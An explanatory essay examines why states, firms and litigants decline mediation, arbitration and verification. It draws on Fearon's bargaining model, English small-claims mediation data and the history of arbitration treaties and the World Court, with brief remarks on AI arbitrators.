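# Why rivals decline arbitration, verification and mediation that would help them, and what this implies for AI

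## What the tools do and why refusing them is a puzzle

A mediator proposes a settlement to a dispute, an arbitrator decides one, and verification gives each side evidence about whether the other is keeping its promises. All three are coordination tools, meaning procedures, institutions or devices that help parties reach, check or enforce an agreement. States, firms and litigants often refuse them, and sometimes then enter wars, arms races or lawsuits that cost far more than the tool would have. Their reasons also matter for AI, because people now propose AI systems for all three jobs.

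### A proposal, a decision, or evidence

Mediation requires the least of rivals. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) defines it as a process in which a third party helps two or more parties, with their consent, to develop agreements that all of them can accept. Under the 1907 Hague Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes, a mediator's proposals are only advice, and the mediator's role ends as soon as either party declares that it does not accept them. The convention does not even require a state that agrees to mediation to stop mobilising its army.

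Arbitration commits the parties to more. They pick their own judges, and under the same treaty a state that goes to arbitration undertakes to "submit in good faith to the Award". Each party can therefore refuse to enter arbitration, but once it has entered, it must accept the result. The treaty also provides for a commission of inquiry, which is weaker because it only reports the facts of a dispute and leaves the parties free to decide how to respond.

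Verification applies once there is an agreement to check. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divides it into three steps: monitor what the parties do, analyse the data, and judge whether a party is complying. The last step is partly political, because governments weigh more than the data. A state can monitor a rival unilaterally, by satellite or with spies, without the rival's consent. Cooperative monitoring, such as on-site inspection, requires that consent, so the rival can refuse it.

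### The puzzle in numbers

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who weigh the losses from war still fight. Both sides know beforehand that a war will destroy something. They could instead agree to whatever division the war would produce and keep what the fighting would have destroyed. Even if each side expects to gain from the war, that doesn't explain why they fight, since a deal could leave both with more still. Powell (2006) calls this the inefficiency puzzle.

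Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 100, which they can divide between them. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 10. A party's outside option is what it expects to get if there is no agreement. For A that is 60 − 10 = 50, and for B it is 40 − 10 = 30. A should therefore accept any settlement that gives it 50 or more, and B should concede up to 70, which would leave it with the 30 it expects from fighting. The settlements that give A between 50 and 70, which both sides prefer to a fight, make up the bargaining range.

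The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two costs. In Fearon's general version, which assumes risk-neutral parties, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c*'s are the costs of fighting, all measured as shares of the prize. If A gets stronger, the range moves up but does not close. A weak party faces worse terms but still has something to gain from a deal.

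Suppose a tool costs A and B 1 each and lets them settle when they would otherwise certainly fight. The fight would destroy 20 and the tool costs 2 in total, so together they gain 18. If they settle at 60, A ends up with 59 instead of the 50 it could expect from fighting, and B ends up with 39 instead of 30. The puzzle is why either of them would refuse.

One explanation is that the tool might not help much. The figure of 18 assumes that the two parties would certainly fight without the tool and certainly settle with it. If the tool only makes settlement more likely, each extra percentage point is worth 0.2 to the pair, so a tool that costs them 2 has to raise the chance of settlement by at least ten points to cover that cost. Parties who would probably settle anyway can reasonably decline it.

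Fearon's result also rests on three assumptions: there is some true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the parties can divide the prize. The third looks the weakest. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War was which prince would take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily share. Fearon replies that parties can usually add money, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots; Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Where parties don't do this, he suspects that the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the disputed issue. Powell argues that indivisible issues are a problem of trust, because the parties could toss a coin for the throne if each trusted the other to accept losing.

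The same reasoning applies outside war. A trial is also a costly gamble in which each side has an outside option, and Fearon notes that his analysis parallels economic work on why litigants fail to settle before trial.

### How two sensible parties can miss a deal

Fearon finds two explanations that hold even if everyone is rational. One is private information, meaning something one party knows about its strength, costs or wishes that the other does not.

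Suppose B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 2, and only B knows which. B would concede up to 70 if the cost is 10, but only up to 62 if it is 2. A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the cost is 10. If A demands 62, it gets 62 for sure. If it demands 70, it has a 75 per cent chance of getting 70 and a 25 per cent chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 65. So A demands 70, and one time in four they fight a war, even though both would have been better off settling at 61.

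If B simply announced that its cost was 2, A would have no reason to believe it, because a B with a cost of 10 would make the same claim and would save 8 if A believed it. Fearon proves a version of this: if B loses nothing by making an announcement, then in any equilibrium where A doesn't pick its demand at random, A demands the same amount whatever B announces, and the risk of war doesn't change. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

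Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem: a party cannot bind itself now to a promise that it will later want to break. In the original example, where both sides know each other's costs, suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year, and that nearly all the value of the prize lies in the years after that. The two could agree on 60 for A today. But next year B's outside option will be 10 − 10 = 0, and A will be able to reopen the deal and take everything. B therefore does better to fight now for an expected 30. A also loses, because it expects only 50 from a fight and would have preferred a binding deal at 60. Both would be better off if A could bind itself, but nobody can enforce its promise.

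In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that one of the main reasons was the Finns' fear that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. Even a clever proposal from a mediator about the islands would not have reduced that fear.

These two explanations don't show why rivals fight in some disputes and not in others. Rivals nearly always have secrets, and states never have a world government to hold them to their word, yet most of the time they don't fight. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon himself accepts that constant features cannot explain why one dispute ends in a deal and another does not. Secrets alone likewise cannot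 explain why a party refused a tool, because parties that accepted had secrets too. An explanation has to identify some other difference between those that refused and those that accepted.

### Four kinds of non-adoption

It is easy to lump together four quite different events under "they refused".

In its reply to the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum of July 1914, Serbia offered to put the quarrel before the court at The Hague or the great powers, but Austria-Hungary rejected the offer and declared war three days later. The United Nations guidance lists several reasons why parties withhold consent to mediation, including that they hope to win by force, fear that mediation threatens their sovereignty, or do not understand what mediation is. Parties can also pretend to accept, so a count of stated acceptances can include some that are not real. In the same crisis, the German chancellor, Bethmann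 Hollweg, pretended to go along with a British plan for a mediation conference because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor.

A government can sign a treaty and then not ratify it. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty's preparatory commission still began building a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which the Secretary-General called unprecedented in scope in the foreword to a United Nations (2007) expert report on verification. The holdouts are blocking the more intrusive part, on-site inspection, which cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. In the American case, it makes little sense to ask why "the state" refused, because one part of it agreed and another did not.

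Parties can also build a tool and then never use it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has a court that offers both conciliation, whose recommendations a state may decline, and arbitration, whose award is binding. According to the OSCE's *History and mandate*, the court's founding convention took effect in December 1994 and has 34 states parties. The OSCE reports that the court has never heard a case. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site in another member state. The OPCW (2025), which runs the convention, reports that no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

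When OPCW members had suspicions about chemical weapons, they asked the organization to investigate through other, improvised field operations. They seem to have wanted the facts without invoking their guaranteed inspection rights. UNIDIR points out that such rights may deter cheating, and a perfect deterrent would never be used. Deterrence doesn't explain this case very well, though, because members still had suspicions.

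Finally, a party can join and then leave, as North Korea did when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Parties to mediation can likewise withdraw their consent, which the United Nations guidance links to splits inside armed or political groups. Ignorance is a poor explanation for leaving, because a party that leaves has seen how the tool works. But its departure does not show that joining was a mistake, because its situation may have changed since then.

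### A benefit to whom?

In the worked example, the tool saves the pair 18 however they split the prize, but each party's own gain depends on the split. After paying its fee of 1, A gains only if its share is above 51, and B gains only if A's share is below 69. If the tool is arbitration, the arbitrator applies the law, which may have nothing to do with who would win a fight. An award of 45 to A would still leave the pair 18 better off, but B would gain 24 and A would lose 6, so A is right to refuse if it foresees that award. Its refusal will puzzle an outsider who looks only at the total.

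To show that a tool would have benefited the party that refused it, we need to know what that party could get without the tool, what terms the tool would probably have produced, and every drawback of using it. Fees are often the smallest drawback. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Outsiders thought the inspections were an easy way for Iraq to clear its name, but if the paper is right, Saddam thought they threatened his survival.

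It also matters who "the party" is. Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks such leaders are very important in practice. Suppose A's leader bears none of the cost of 10 and expects a victory parade and a longer stay in office, worth 15 to him personally. He will not settle for less than 75 and B will not go above 70, so they cannot agree, even though some deals would leave both B and A's citizens better off than war.

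A party may also refuse a real benefit because it cannot see it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. If we take the costs from the earlier example and assume that Russia's confidence was 95 per cent, Russia would have held out for 85, and Japan would have conceded at most 60. Fearon reports that most historians of the war think Japan would have compromised if Russia had. A deal probably existed that would have served Russia better than the war, but given what its leaders believed, every deal that Japan could accept looked worse than fighting. Weisiger (2024) makes a related point in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, which is that the leaders of today's great powers have not thought the cost of failing to agree on arms limits large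 enough to worry about. People who call their reluctance irrational usually put the risk of nuclear war higher than the leaders do.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a refusal was a mistake. Suppose a mediator proposes that A take 75 and B take 25. B refuses, fights and loses everything, ending up at −10. If B's expected result from fighting was 30, refusing was the better bet, even though it looks like a blunder afterward. Documents from the time that record what a party expected from the fight and from the tool are much better evidence than the outcome. Where none survive, the next best evidence is a comparison across many disputes, provided that the parties who used the tool were in much the same position as those who turned it down.

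## How often disputants refuse mediation, and how much it would have helped them

Civil courts allow that kind of comparison because they handle thousands of similar disputes over money, often offer free mediation, and count the people who turn it down.

### When mediation is voluntary

In the late 1990s the Central London County Court ran a pilot scheme that offered mediation to litigants, and the legal scholar Hazel Genn evaluated it for the government. The minister Hoon (1998) summarised her findings for Parliament. Of the cases that went to mediation, 62 per cent settled there, and they settled earlier than cases without mediation. The litigants also liked explaining their grievance in their own words. But Hoon said that "only a small minority" of cases went to mediation. People usually quote a figure of about 5 per cent.

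One possible reason for such low uptake is inertia, since busy people tend to leave boxes unticked. The court service tested this from September 2019 with an opt-out pilot for claims of up to £500. Instead of waiting for both parties to ask for mediation, the court booked a session, and a party who didn't want it had to decline. The Law Gazette reported that 67.5 per cent of mediated cases settled, but that about as many parties declined as under the old opt-in system. This surprised the service, which commissioned research into why.

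In May 2021 the service extended the new default to claims of up to £10,000 that people without lawyers had filed online. The court service for England and Wales (HMCTS 2023) compared claims from about five weeks before the change with those from about five weeks after it. The share that went forward to mediation rose from 17 to 21 per cent, and the share of defendants who agreed to it rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The court asked claimants only if the defendant had already agreed, and the share of those claimants who agreed rose from 64 to 69 per cent.

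Even the four-point rise probably overstates the effect of the opt-out default, because HMCTS rewrote its explanation of mediation at the same time and had no control group. Claims under £500 are a rough substitute for one, since they were already opt-out and only the wording changed. Referrals in that group also rose, from 12 to 14 per cent. If the new wording had the same effect on larger claims, the default itself added only about two points.

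However, 21 per cent understates how willing people were to mediate. It is a share of all claims issued, and many defendants never reply to a claim, so nobody asks them about mediation. The Ministry of Justice's impact assessment, *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system* (2023), gives figures for contested claims. In 2022 the courts allocated 105,000 cases to the small claims track, which handles most claims under £10,000. The parties agreed to mediate in 31,000 of them, or about 30 per cent, but then abandoned or cancelled 11,000 of those sessions. Mediators held the other 20,000, and roughly 11,000 cases settled. Refusal was therefore common, but well below the 95 per cent that the London pilot would suggest.

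### Why people declined

HMCTS interviewed 32 litigants, 14 of whom had opted out of mediation. Some of these 14 were sure they were right and wanted a judge to say so. Others had already made offers they considered fair, only to have them rejected or ignored, or didn't trust the other side to negotiate honestly. A few misunderstood the process and thought, for instance, that the mediator would rule on the evidence. But ignorance can't be the main cause. Organisations presumably sue more often than individuals and know the system better, yet 59 per cent of claimant organisations agreed to mediation under opt-out, compared with 73 per cent of individual claimants.

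Overconfidence can stop two sides from settling a lawsuit, much as Russia's overconfidence ruled out a settlement before the war of 1904. If each side in a £2,000 claim thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and a hearing would cost each of them £200, the claimant won't accept less than £1,400 and the defendant won't pay more than £600.

An English small-claims mediator can do little about a party's overconfidence. The mediator spends up to an hour phoning each side in turn, hasn't seen the documents in the case, and may not advise anyone on what to settle for. Some users complained to HMCTS, the courts service, that the mediator was little more than a messenger. A mediator working this way can discover that the two parties are closer than they thought, but can't tell either of them that its evidence is weak.

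### Why a 62 per cent settlement rate can mislead

The 62 per cent settlement rate in Genn's figures probably overstates how often mediation would have worked for the 95 per cent of litigants who refused it, because those who accepted were likely the ones who most wanted to settle. This is a selection effect, which arises when the people who choose a tool differ from those who refuse it.

Suppose both parties accept mediation in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 31 of those 50 settle, which is 62 per cent. If the court forces the other 950 to mediate and 30 per cent of them settle, that adds 285 settlements, for a total of 316. The settlement rate falls to about 32 per cent, even though the mediators are no worse than before and have settled ten times as many cases.

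The rate at the Central London court fell to below 40 per cent in both 2000 and 2003. Courts in this period began to promote mediation and came to impose cost penalties on litigants who unreasonably refused it (Clark 2022, *Mandatory Mediation in England and Wales*). Later users may therefore have included more people who mediated reluctantly.

Selection doesn't always matter this much. A review by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, cited by Clark, found that compulsory schemes in Australia and the United States did not always have much lower settlement rates than voluntary ones. Ontario made mediation automatic for many civil cases in 1999, and the Ministry of Justice reports that 40 per cent of mediated cases in two of the three districts settled at the session or within a week.

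Even if volunteers were exactly like everyone else, some might have settled without mediation. Most civil cases that settle do so without a mediator, often just before the hearing. If 25 of the 50 volunteers would have settled anyway, mediation produced only 6 of the 31 settlements, although it may have made the other 25 happen sooner.

The worst results for mediation come from a study that compared mediated cases with unmediated ones. The Ministry of Justice had judges mediate discrimination cases at employment tribunals in Newcastle, Birmingham and central London. According to the Litigation Letter's *Judicial mediators fail*, the study found no statistically significant effect on how many cases settled or otherwise ended without a hearing, and mediation raised net costs by £880 a case. A pilot in three cities could miss a modest effect on settlement, but any savings from such an effect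 did not cover the cost of mediating. Judges are expensive mediators and discrimination claims are bitter, so the result is weaker evidence about free telephone mediation over an unpaid bill. Still, litigants who declined judicial mediation seem to have missed very little.

### Low uptake without many refusals

In February 2021 the government began offering free mediation to landlords and tenants in eviction cases. The Ministry of Justice's review, *Rental Mediation Service Pilot* (2023), reports that officials had expected up to 10,000 suitable cases in six months, of which 3,000 would settle. By the time the pilot closed in October, it had received 22. Landlords declined in seven of these, and the mediators couldn't reach one or both parties in another six. The remaining nine went to mediation and four reached agreement, but a judge rejected one of the agreements.

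The pandemic explains part of the shortfall. Emergency protections for tenants held eviction claims below 19,000 between January and September, compared with the 40,000 officials had forecast. But officials had assumed that at least a tenth of claims would suit mediation, which would still have been about 1,900.

Only seven of the missing cases were refusals by a landlord. Tenants could enter the scheme only through a duty adviser, a lawyer who gives free help at court, and most tenants never attended the review stage where they would have met one. The advisers were also wary. The *Duty Adviser Infographic* summarises a survey in which 25 advisers thought mediation appropriate in some eviction cases, but 30 had never referred a case to the service.

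They had reasons for this. The housing barrister Watkinson (2023) points out in *Possession Claims Mediation Pilot Re-thought* that the scheme offered a one-hour session with a mediator who might know little housing law. A tenant who agreed to leave could be classed as "intentionally homeless" and lose the right to council help with rehousing. The government had written to councils that agreeing to leave in mediation would not by itself count against a tenant, but an adviser whose client might become homeless could reasonably want more than a letter. Landlords who had already waited months for a hearing also had little reason to negotiate, because in many of these cases the court had to grant possession if the paperwork was in order.

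Traders rarely agreed to use the European Union's online dispute platform, although it drew two to three million visitors a year. The platform let customers with a complaint about an internet purchase ask the trader to take the matter to an out-of-court dispute body, and traders had to link to it from their websites. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which closed the platform on 20 July 2025, states that only 2 per cent of complaints received a positive reply from the trader. That was about 200 cases a year across the Union, which implies around 10,000 complaints a year.

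Some of the other traders may have refunded the customer. But for a trader who didn't want to pay, ignoring the complaint was usually the best move. Few people will sue a foreign shop over a pair of headphones, so the trader could keep the money at almost no cost. Refusing mediation is puzzling only if both sides would otherwise pay for a fight. Here the customer would probably give up, and mediation could offer the trader nothing better. An AI arbitrator that needed the trader's consent would have the same difficulty, however cheap and fair it was.

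### What happened when England made mediation compulsory

English courts long avoided forcing anyone to mediate. In 2004 the Court of Appeal said in *Halsey v Milton Keynes NHS Trust* that compulsion would obstruct the right to a court hearing. Clark traces how judges and officials moved away from this position, and in 2021 the Civil Justice Council concluded that compulsion was lawful. Compulsory mediation began on 22 May 2024 for certain small claims for money, according to *Small claims mandatory mediation pilot*, a briefing by the law firm Anthony Collins.

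The parties have to attend a free telephone session of up to an hour, but they don't have to settle. The ministry's July 2023 policy paper, *Increasing the use of mediation in the civil justice system*, ruled out individual exemptions because officials feared "a culture of avoidance". If a party misses the session without a good excuse, a judge can order it to pay some of the other side's costs or even decide the case against it, whereas nobody has comparable power over a state that ignores a mediator.

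The minister Sarah Sackman gave figures for roughly the first full year in a written answer to Parliament, *Mediation* (2026). Monthly data from HMCTS (2026) cover the next year.

| Period | Referred | Sessions held | Settled | Share of sessions that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, voluntary (Ministry of Justice) | 42,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 52.5% |
| August 2024 to August 2025, compulsory (Sackman) | 81,206 | 56,268 | 19,536 | 35% |
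| August 2025 to July 2026, compulsory (HMCTS) | 117,830 | 85,149 | 23,642 | 28% |

The counts for 2022 are rounded, which is why they don't quite produce 52.5 per cent.

Attendance rose after mediation became compulsory. Mediators held 48 sessions for every 100 referrals under the voluntary scheme, 69 in the first year of compulsion, 72 in the second, and about 90 in June and July 2026. This is only a rough measure of attendance, since a session in July may come from a referral in May, and a case can end before its appointment. Not every no-show is a refusal. Acas, the public conciliation service for employment disputes, closed about 19 per cent of its early conciliation cases in the last quarter of 2025 without the parties engaging, mostly because it couldn't reach the claimant.

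The settlement rate fell, roughly as we would expect from the selection effect. The ministry had forecast a rate of 35 per cent, within a range of 15 to 55, and had calculated that the court service would save money only if the rate stayed above 25.4 per cent. The rate was slightly below that level in March and April 2026, and was back up to 26.6 per cent by July. But the number of settlements more than doubled compared with 2022.

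These figures also allow a guess at how often the reluctant parties settled. Suppose that 20,000 of the 85,149 sessions in the latest year involved people who would have volunteered anyway, and that they settled at the old rate of 52.5 per cent. Those sessions would account for 10,500 settlements, leaving 13,142 from the other 65,149 sessions, a rate of about 20 per cent. This suggests that about one in five of those who would have refused mediation could settle once they were on the phone. The guess is crude, because the mix of claims has changed since 2022 and the compulsory scheme at first left out some types of claim.

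### Was refusing a mistake?

The ministry estimates that going to a small-claims hearing costs a business £1,214, while a mediation session costs £54, the value of two hours of a manager's time. Mediation therefore pays for itself if it raises the chance of avoiding a hearing by about 4.4 percentage points. A reluctant business that settles one time in five would only just clear that threshold if three-quarters of those settlements would have happened anyway, because the remaining five points are worth £61.

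So the average refuser was probably too pessimistic about mediation, though the sums at stake were small. This conclusion depends heavily on the £1,214 figure, which comes from small businesses' own estimates of what a legal dispute cost them. Only a few of those businesses had started court proceedings. If a hearing costs £500 instead, mediation has to add nearly 11 points, and more than half of the reluctant settlements would have to be settlements that would not have happened otherwise.

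Nobody knows what that share is. Kirsty Swann, an HMCTS manager, said at a public event that a lot of cases settle out of court as the hearing approaches. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that about 25 per cent of its vehicle hire and damage cases where liability is not in dispute settle during the mediation call, but it calls any estimate of what would otherwise have happened "speculative". The government promised a formal evaluation for the summer of 2026. To answer the question, an evaluation would need to compare mediated cases with similar unmediated ones, and a scheme with no exemptions leaves few unmediated cases.

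The average also doesn't show how claimants differ. In the opt-out trial, settlements for money averaged 54 per cent of the sum claimed. Consider a business with a £5,000 claim and a 90 per cent chance of winning. A hearing is worth 4,500 − 1,214 = £3,286 to it, while a typical settlement would bring £2,700. It should turn down that settlement, but it could do so at the end of the call and still have a hearing, where nothing said in the session would be admissible. A strong case is therefore a weaker reason to skip the call than to reject a poor offer. Skipping the call makes sense only if the business also thinks the other side is very unlikely to offer much more than the average. Many of the people HMCTS interviewed did think that, because they had already tried to negotiate and failed.

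## Why states keep binding arbitration away from their main disputes

A business in small-claims mediation can hang up the call and wait for its hearing, but a state that agrees to arbitration promises to obey the award before anyone knows what it will be. States have still arbitrated often. Noyes (2011), in *William Howard Taft and the Taft Arbitration Treaties*, counts more than 200 arbitral tribunals that countries set up between 1795 and 1914, and more than 120 arbitration treaties between pairs of countries from 1900 to 1914. But governments mostly decided case by case whether to arbitrate, and they seldom did so for the disputes that mattered most to them.

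### What a state gives up

In the earlier example, A and B expect 50 and 30 from fighting over something worth 100. Suppose a tribunal is equally likely to award A 80 or 30, and charges each side a fee of 1. On average, A would end up with 54 and B with 44. Both would do better than by fighting, so both should sign an arbitration agreement.

A would have refused a mediator's proposal of 30 for A, and B would have refused a proposal of 80 for A. Either refusal would have led to a fight. Arbitration avoids the fight because both sides give up the right to refuse, but half the time this leaves A with 29 when it could have expected 50 from fighting.

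A can still disobey, since no police force will enforce the award. If the award is 30, A will reject it and fight unless it would lose more than 20 through retaliation and damage to its reputation. Suppose A is so powerful that it would lose only 5 by disobeying, while B has to obey. B then gets 20 when it loses the case and 30 from the war that follows when it wins. That averages 25, or 24 after the fee, compared with the 30 B could have had by fighting at once. So a tribunal that can bind only the weaker party may leave that party worse off than having no tribunal.

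An award can also affect disputes that are not before the tribunal. A gains only 4 on average from going to arbitration. If A has three similar disputes with other neighbours, and a ruling in this one would lower what it can expect from each by 2, it would lose 6 in those disputes, more than it gains in this one.

The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had this kind of worry in July 1896, when he was negotiating a general arbitration treaty with the United States. According to Hansard, he told the House of Lords that compulsory arbitration might encourage "speculative claims", brought without much hope of winning, to please a government's public or put pressure on a rival. Such claims could do harm even if the arbitrator rejected them, because a long case left ownership uncertain. One African arbitration had already left land in that position for seven or eight years. Salisbury also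 expected the United States to take up the claims of Latin American republics, so Britain could not judge the treaty by American moderation alone.

### Why a fair arbitrator may not be good enough

If A is stronger, with an 80 per cent chance of winning instead of 60, its outside option rises to 70 and B's falls to 10. An unbiased arbitrator finds their legal claims equally good, so each can expect 50, or 49 after the fee. B gains 39 by going to arbitration and A loses 21, so A would be foolish to accept even though the arbitrator is fair. An AI arbitrator that charged nothing would only cut A's loss to 20.

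A fight still costs each side 10 and arbitration costs each side 1, so both gain from arbitration only if A's expected percentage share under it is within nine points of A's percentage chance of winning the fight. If the share is more than nine points below that chance, A should refuse, and if it is more than nine points above, B should. When A would refuse, B could offer to pay A to accept arbitration, but two parties who can agree on that payment can probably agree on a settlement without an arbitrator.

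Outsiders often can't do this calculation because they don't know how strong A is. *Managing A Conflict* (Balzer and Schneider 2018) models voluntary arbitration in which each party has private information about how it would do if the conflict escalated. If A privately knows its chance of winning is 80 per cent, it will refuse terms that look generous to someone who thinks the chance is 60 per cent.

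A state that refuses arbitration may face no fight, like the online traders who ignored complaints. If A already holds all of a disputed territory and B will not fight for it, A's outside option is close to 100 and no arbitrator can improve on that. Salisbury was in this position in British Guiana, where Venezuela claimed about two-thirds of the colony. He would arbitrate over the unsettled land but not over the districts where British colonists had lived for years.

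### The treaty of 1897

The American secretary of state, Richard Olney, wanted arbitration to cover as many disputes as possible and its awards to be securely binding. Nevins's *Olney-Pauncefote Treaty* describes the compromise he reached with the British ambassador, Julian Pauncefote, in January 1897. Claims for money and most other disputes not about territory would go to full arbitration. Territorial disputes could go to a court of six judges, whose award would bind only if at least five of them agreed. Since each country would supply three of the judges, neither could lose territory unless at least two of its own judges voted against it.

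President Cleveland told the Senate that the treaty made war between the two countries "a remote possibility". Within weeks, the Senate's foreign relations committee started narrowing it. Cables in the Otago Witness' *The Arbitration Treaty* (February 1897) report that the committee wanted to drop King Oscar of Sweden as umpire and to exclude questions of foreign or domestic policy unless both countries made a special agreement. The Thames Star's *The Arbitration Treaty* reported in March that the committee also wanted to replace the judges with presidential nominees confirmed by the Senate.

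On 5 May the Senate voted 43 to 26 for ratification, according to Voteview's *55th Congress > Senate > Vote 34*. That was three votes short of the required two-thirds. Fear of losing control explains the amendments well but the final vote poorly, because by then the treaty let the Senate refuse almost any important case. Some of the 26 must have had other reasons, and an obvious one was that many Irish-American voters were hostile to any treaty with Britain.

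### Germany at The Hague

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed requiring states to arbitrate certain kinds of minor dispute, with an exception for vital interests and national honour. Germany objected even to this. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, wrote in his diary that the chief German delegate, Count Münster, had told him that Germany could mobilise its army in ten days, that no other power could, and that arbitration would therefore only give its rivals time to get ready.

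The count was describing an outside option. If Germany's advantage lay in moving first, a procedure that took months would have weakened its position even if every arbitrator ruled in its favour. The conference dropped compulsory arbitration and created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which Germany accepted. Despite its name, the court is a list of arbitrators whom states may choose to use.

When the powers met again in 1907, 32 delegations voted for a worldwide treaty that would make arbitration compulsory for a short list of subjects. Nine, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, voted against it, and three abstained. The plan failed because the conference worked by near-unanimity. Germany evidently objected to binding itself to everyone in advance. It said it would make such treaties with partners it chose, and it had signed one with Britain in 1904. It also agreed to arbitrate with France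 over a scuffle in Casablanca, where a German consul had tried to help deserters escape from the French Foreign Legion. The tribunal divided the blame in 1909, and both governments accepted the result.

### Taft and the Senate

The United States meanwhile signed a series of weak arbitration treaties. Noyes explains that those of 1904 and 1905 excluded disputes that affected the "vital interests, the independence, or the honor" of either country. Even so, the Senate insisted on approving each arbitration separately. President Theodore Roosevelt thought this made the treaties mere agreements to agree, and at first refused to ratify them. He later gave in, and in 1908 and 1909 the United States ratified 22 treaties on the Senate's terms.

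His successor, William Howard Taft, wanted to remove the exceptions. His treaties of August 1911 with Britain and France covered any claim of right that a tribunal could decide by "principles of law or equity". If the two governments disagreed about whether a dispute qualified, a commission of three members from each side would decide. At least five of the six had to agree before the case went to arbitration, so the United States could not be forced into it unless at least two of its own commissioners agreed.

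Taft admitted that the United States might lose important arbitration cases. "We cannot make an omelet without breaking eggs," he said. He thought the risk was worth taking because the alternative could be war or an endless arms race.

The committee struck out the paragraph that gave the commission this power, as shown in its markup, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Arbitration with Great Britain* (1911). Senators argued that the constitution did not let them delegate their role in treaties to an international body. Taft replied that nobody had raised this objection in dozens of earlier arbitrations, and Noyes finds this reply persuasive. In March 1912 the Senate approved the treaties by 76 votes to 3, but only after excluding immigration, the debts of individual American states, and the Monroe Doctrine, the policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas. Taft thought the changes crippled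 the treaties and never ratified them.

Senators were afraid of losing the power to choose which disputes went to arbitration. Two American commissioners were a solid protection against foreigners, but the president would probably choose those commissioners, and they could commit the country to an arbitration that the Senate opposed. The Senate would still have had a vote on the terms of each case, though many senators doubted that they could use it to block one. Summers, in *The Senate and the Arbitration and Adjudication of International Disputes*, finds no case in which Congress refused the money that an arbitration treaty required, so senators were not hostile to arbitration as such. Party politics also played a part, since Democrats did not want to give Taft a victory just before an election.

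The Senate probably gave up little by refusing. According to the treaty's preamble, there were for the first time "no important questions of difference outstanding" between Britain and the United States. With war already so unlikely, the treaty could do little to prevent one. Taft hoped for a much larger benefit if other countries copied the treaties until Europe had a network of them. A senator who doubted this would happen had little reason to accept even a small risk over immigration or the Monroe Doctrine.

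### The World Court and the great powers

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states, lets each state decide how much control to give up. A state can accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction by making a declaration, which applies "in relation to any other State accepting the same obligation" (ICJ, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory*, 2022). It can then sue other states that have made declarations, and must appear if they sue it.

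About 75 of the 193 UN members have a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made one. The People's Republic of China disowned the Nationalist government's declaration in 1972, and France withdrew its own in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific.

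Many of the 75 have also excluded the cases they most expect to lose. Britain excludes most claims about nuclear weapons. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Statuut van het Internationaal Gerechtshof* shows that Bulgaria excluded every dispute about the law of the sea in 2015, and that Canada has reserved the right to change its exceptions with immediate effect. In May 1994 Canada excluded disputes over how it enforced fishing rules in the Northwest Atlantic. Ten months later it seized a Spanish trawler there, and in 1998 the court ruled that it could not hear Spain's complaint.

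States also time their acceptance, or its withdrawal, to suit a particular case. Iran made a declaration on 26 June 2023 that covered only the immunity of states and their property, and sued Canada on that subject the next day. Colombia withdrew its declaration on 5 December 2001, one day before Nicaragua sued it over islands and waters in the Caribbean.

A state's exceptions can block its own lawsuits, because a defendant can use the claimant's exceptions as well as its own. France had reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. Norway had no such exception, but in 1957 it used France's to escape a French lawsuit. The United States had reserved the same right in 1946, at the Senate's insistence.

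The United States was still subject to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction when Nicaragua sued it in April 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and backing the Contra rebels. Washington had heard that the case was coming and had announced three days earlier that its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction no longer covered Central America. The court held that this was too late, since the American declaration required six months' notice. The United States stopped taking part in January 1985, gave notice that October that it was ending its acceptance altogether, and lost on most points in June 1986. It then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim for compensation.

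The United States lost some reputation but no money by ignoring the judgment. Obeying it would have meant ending a policy the president thought important. It's hard to show that the administration misjudged its own interests, although its refusal hurt Nicaragua and the court. As the senators of 1911 had feared, the court itself decided whether the United States had agreed to submit the dispute.

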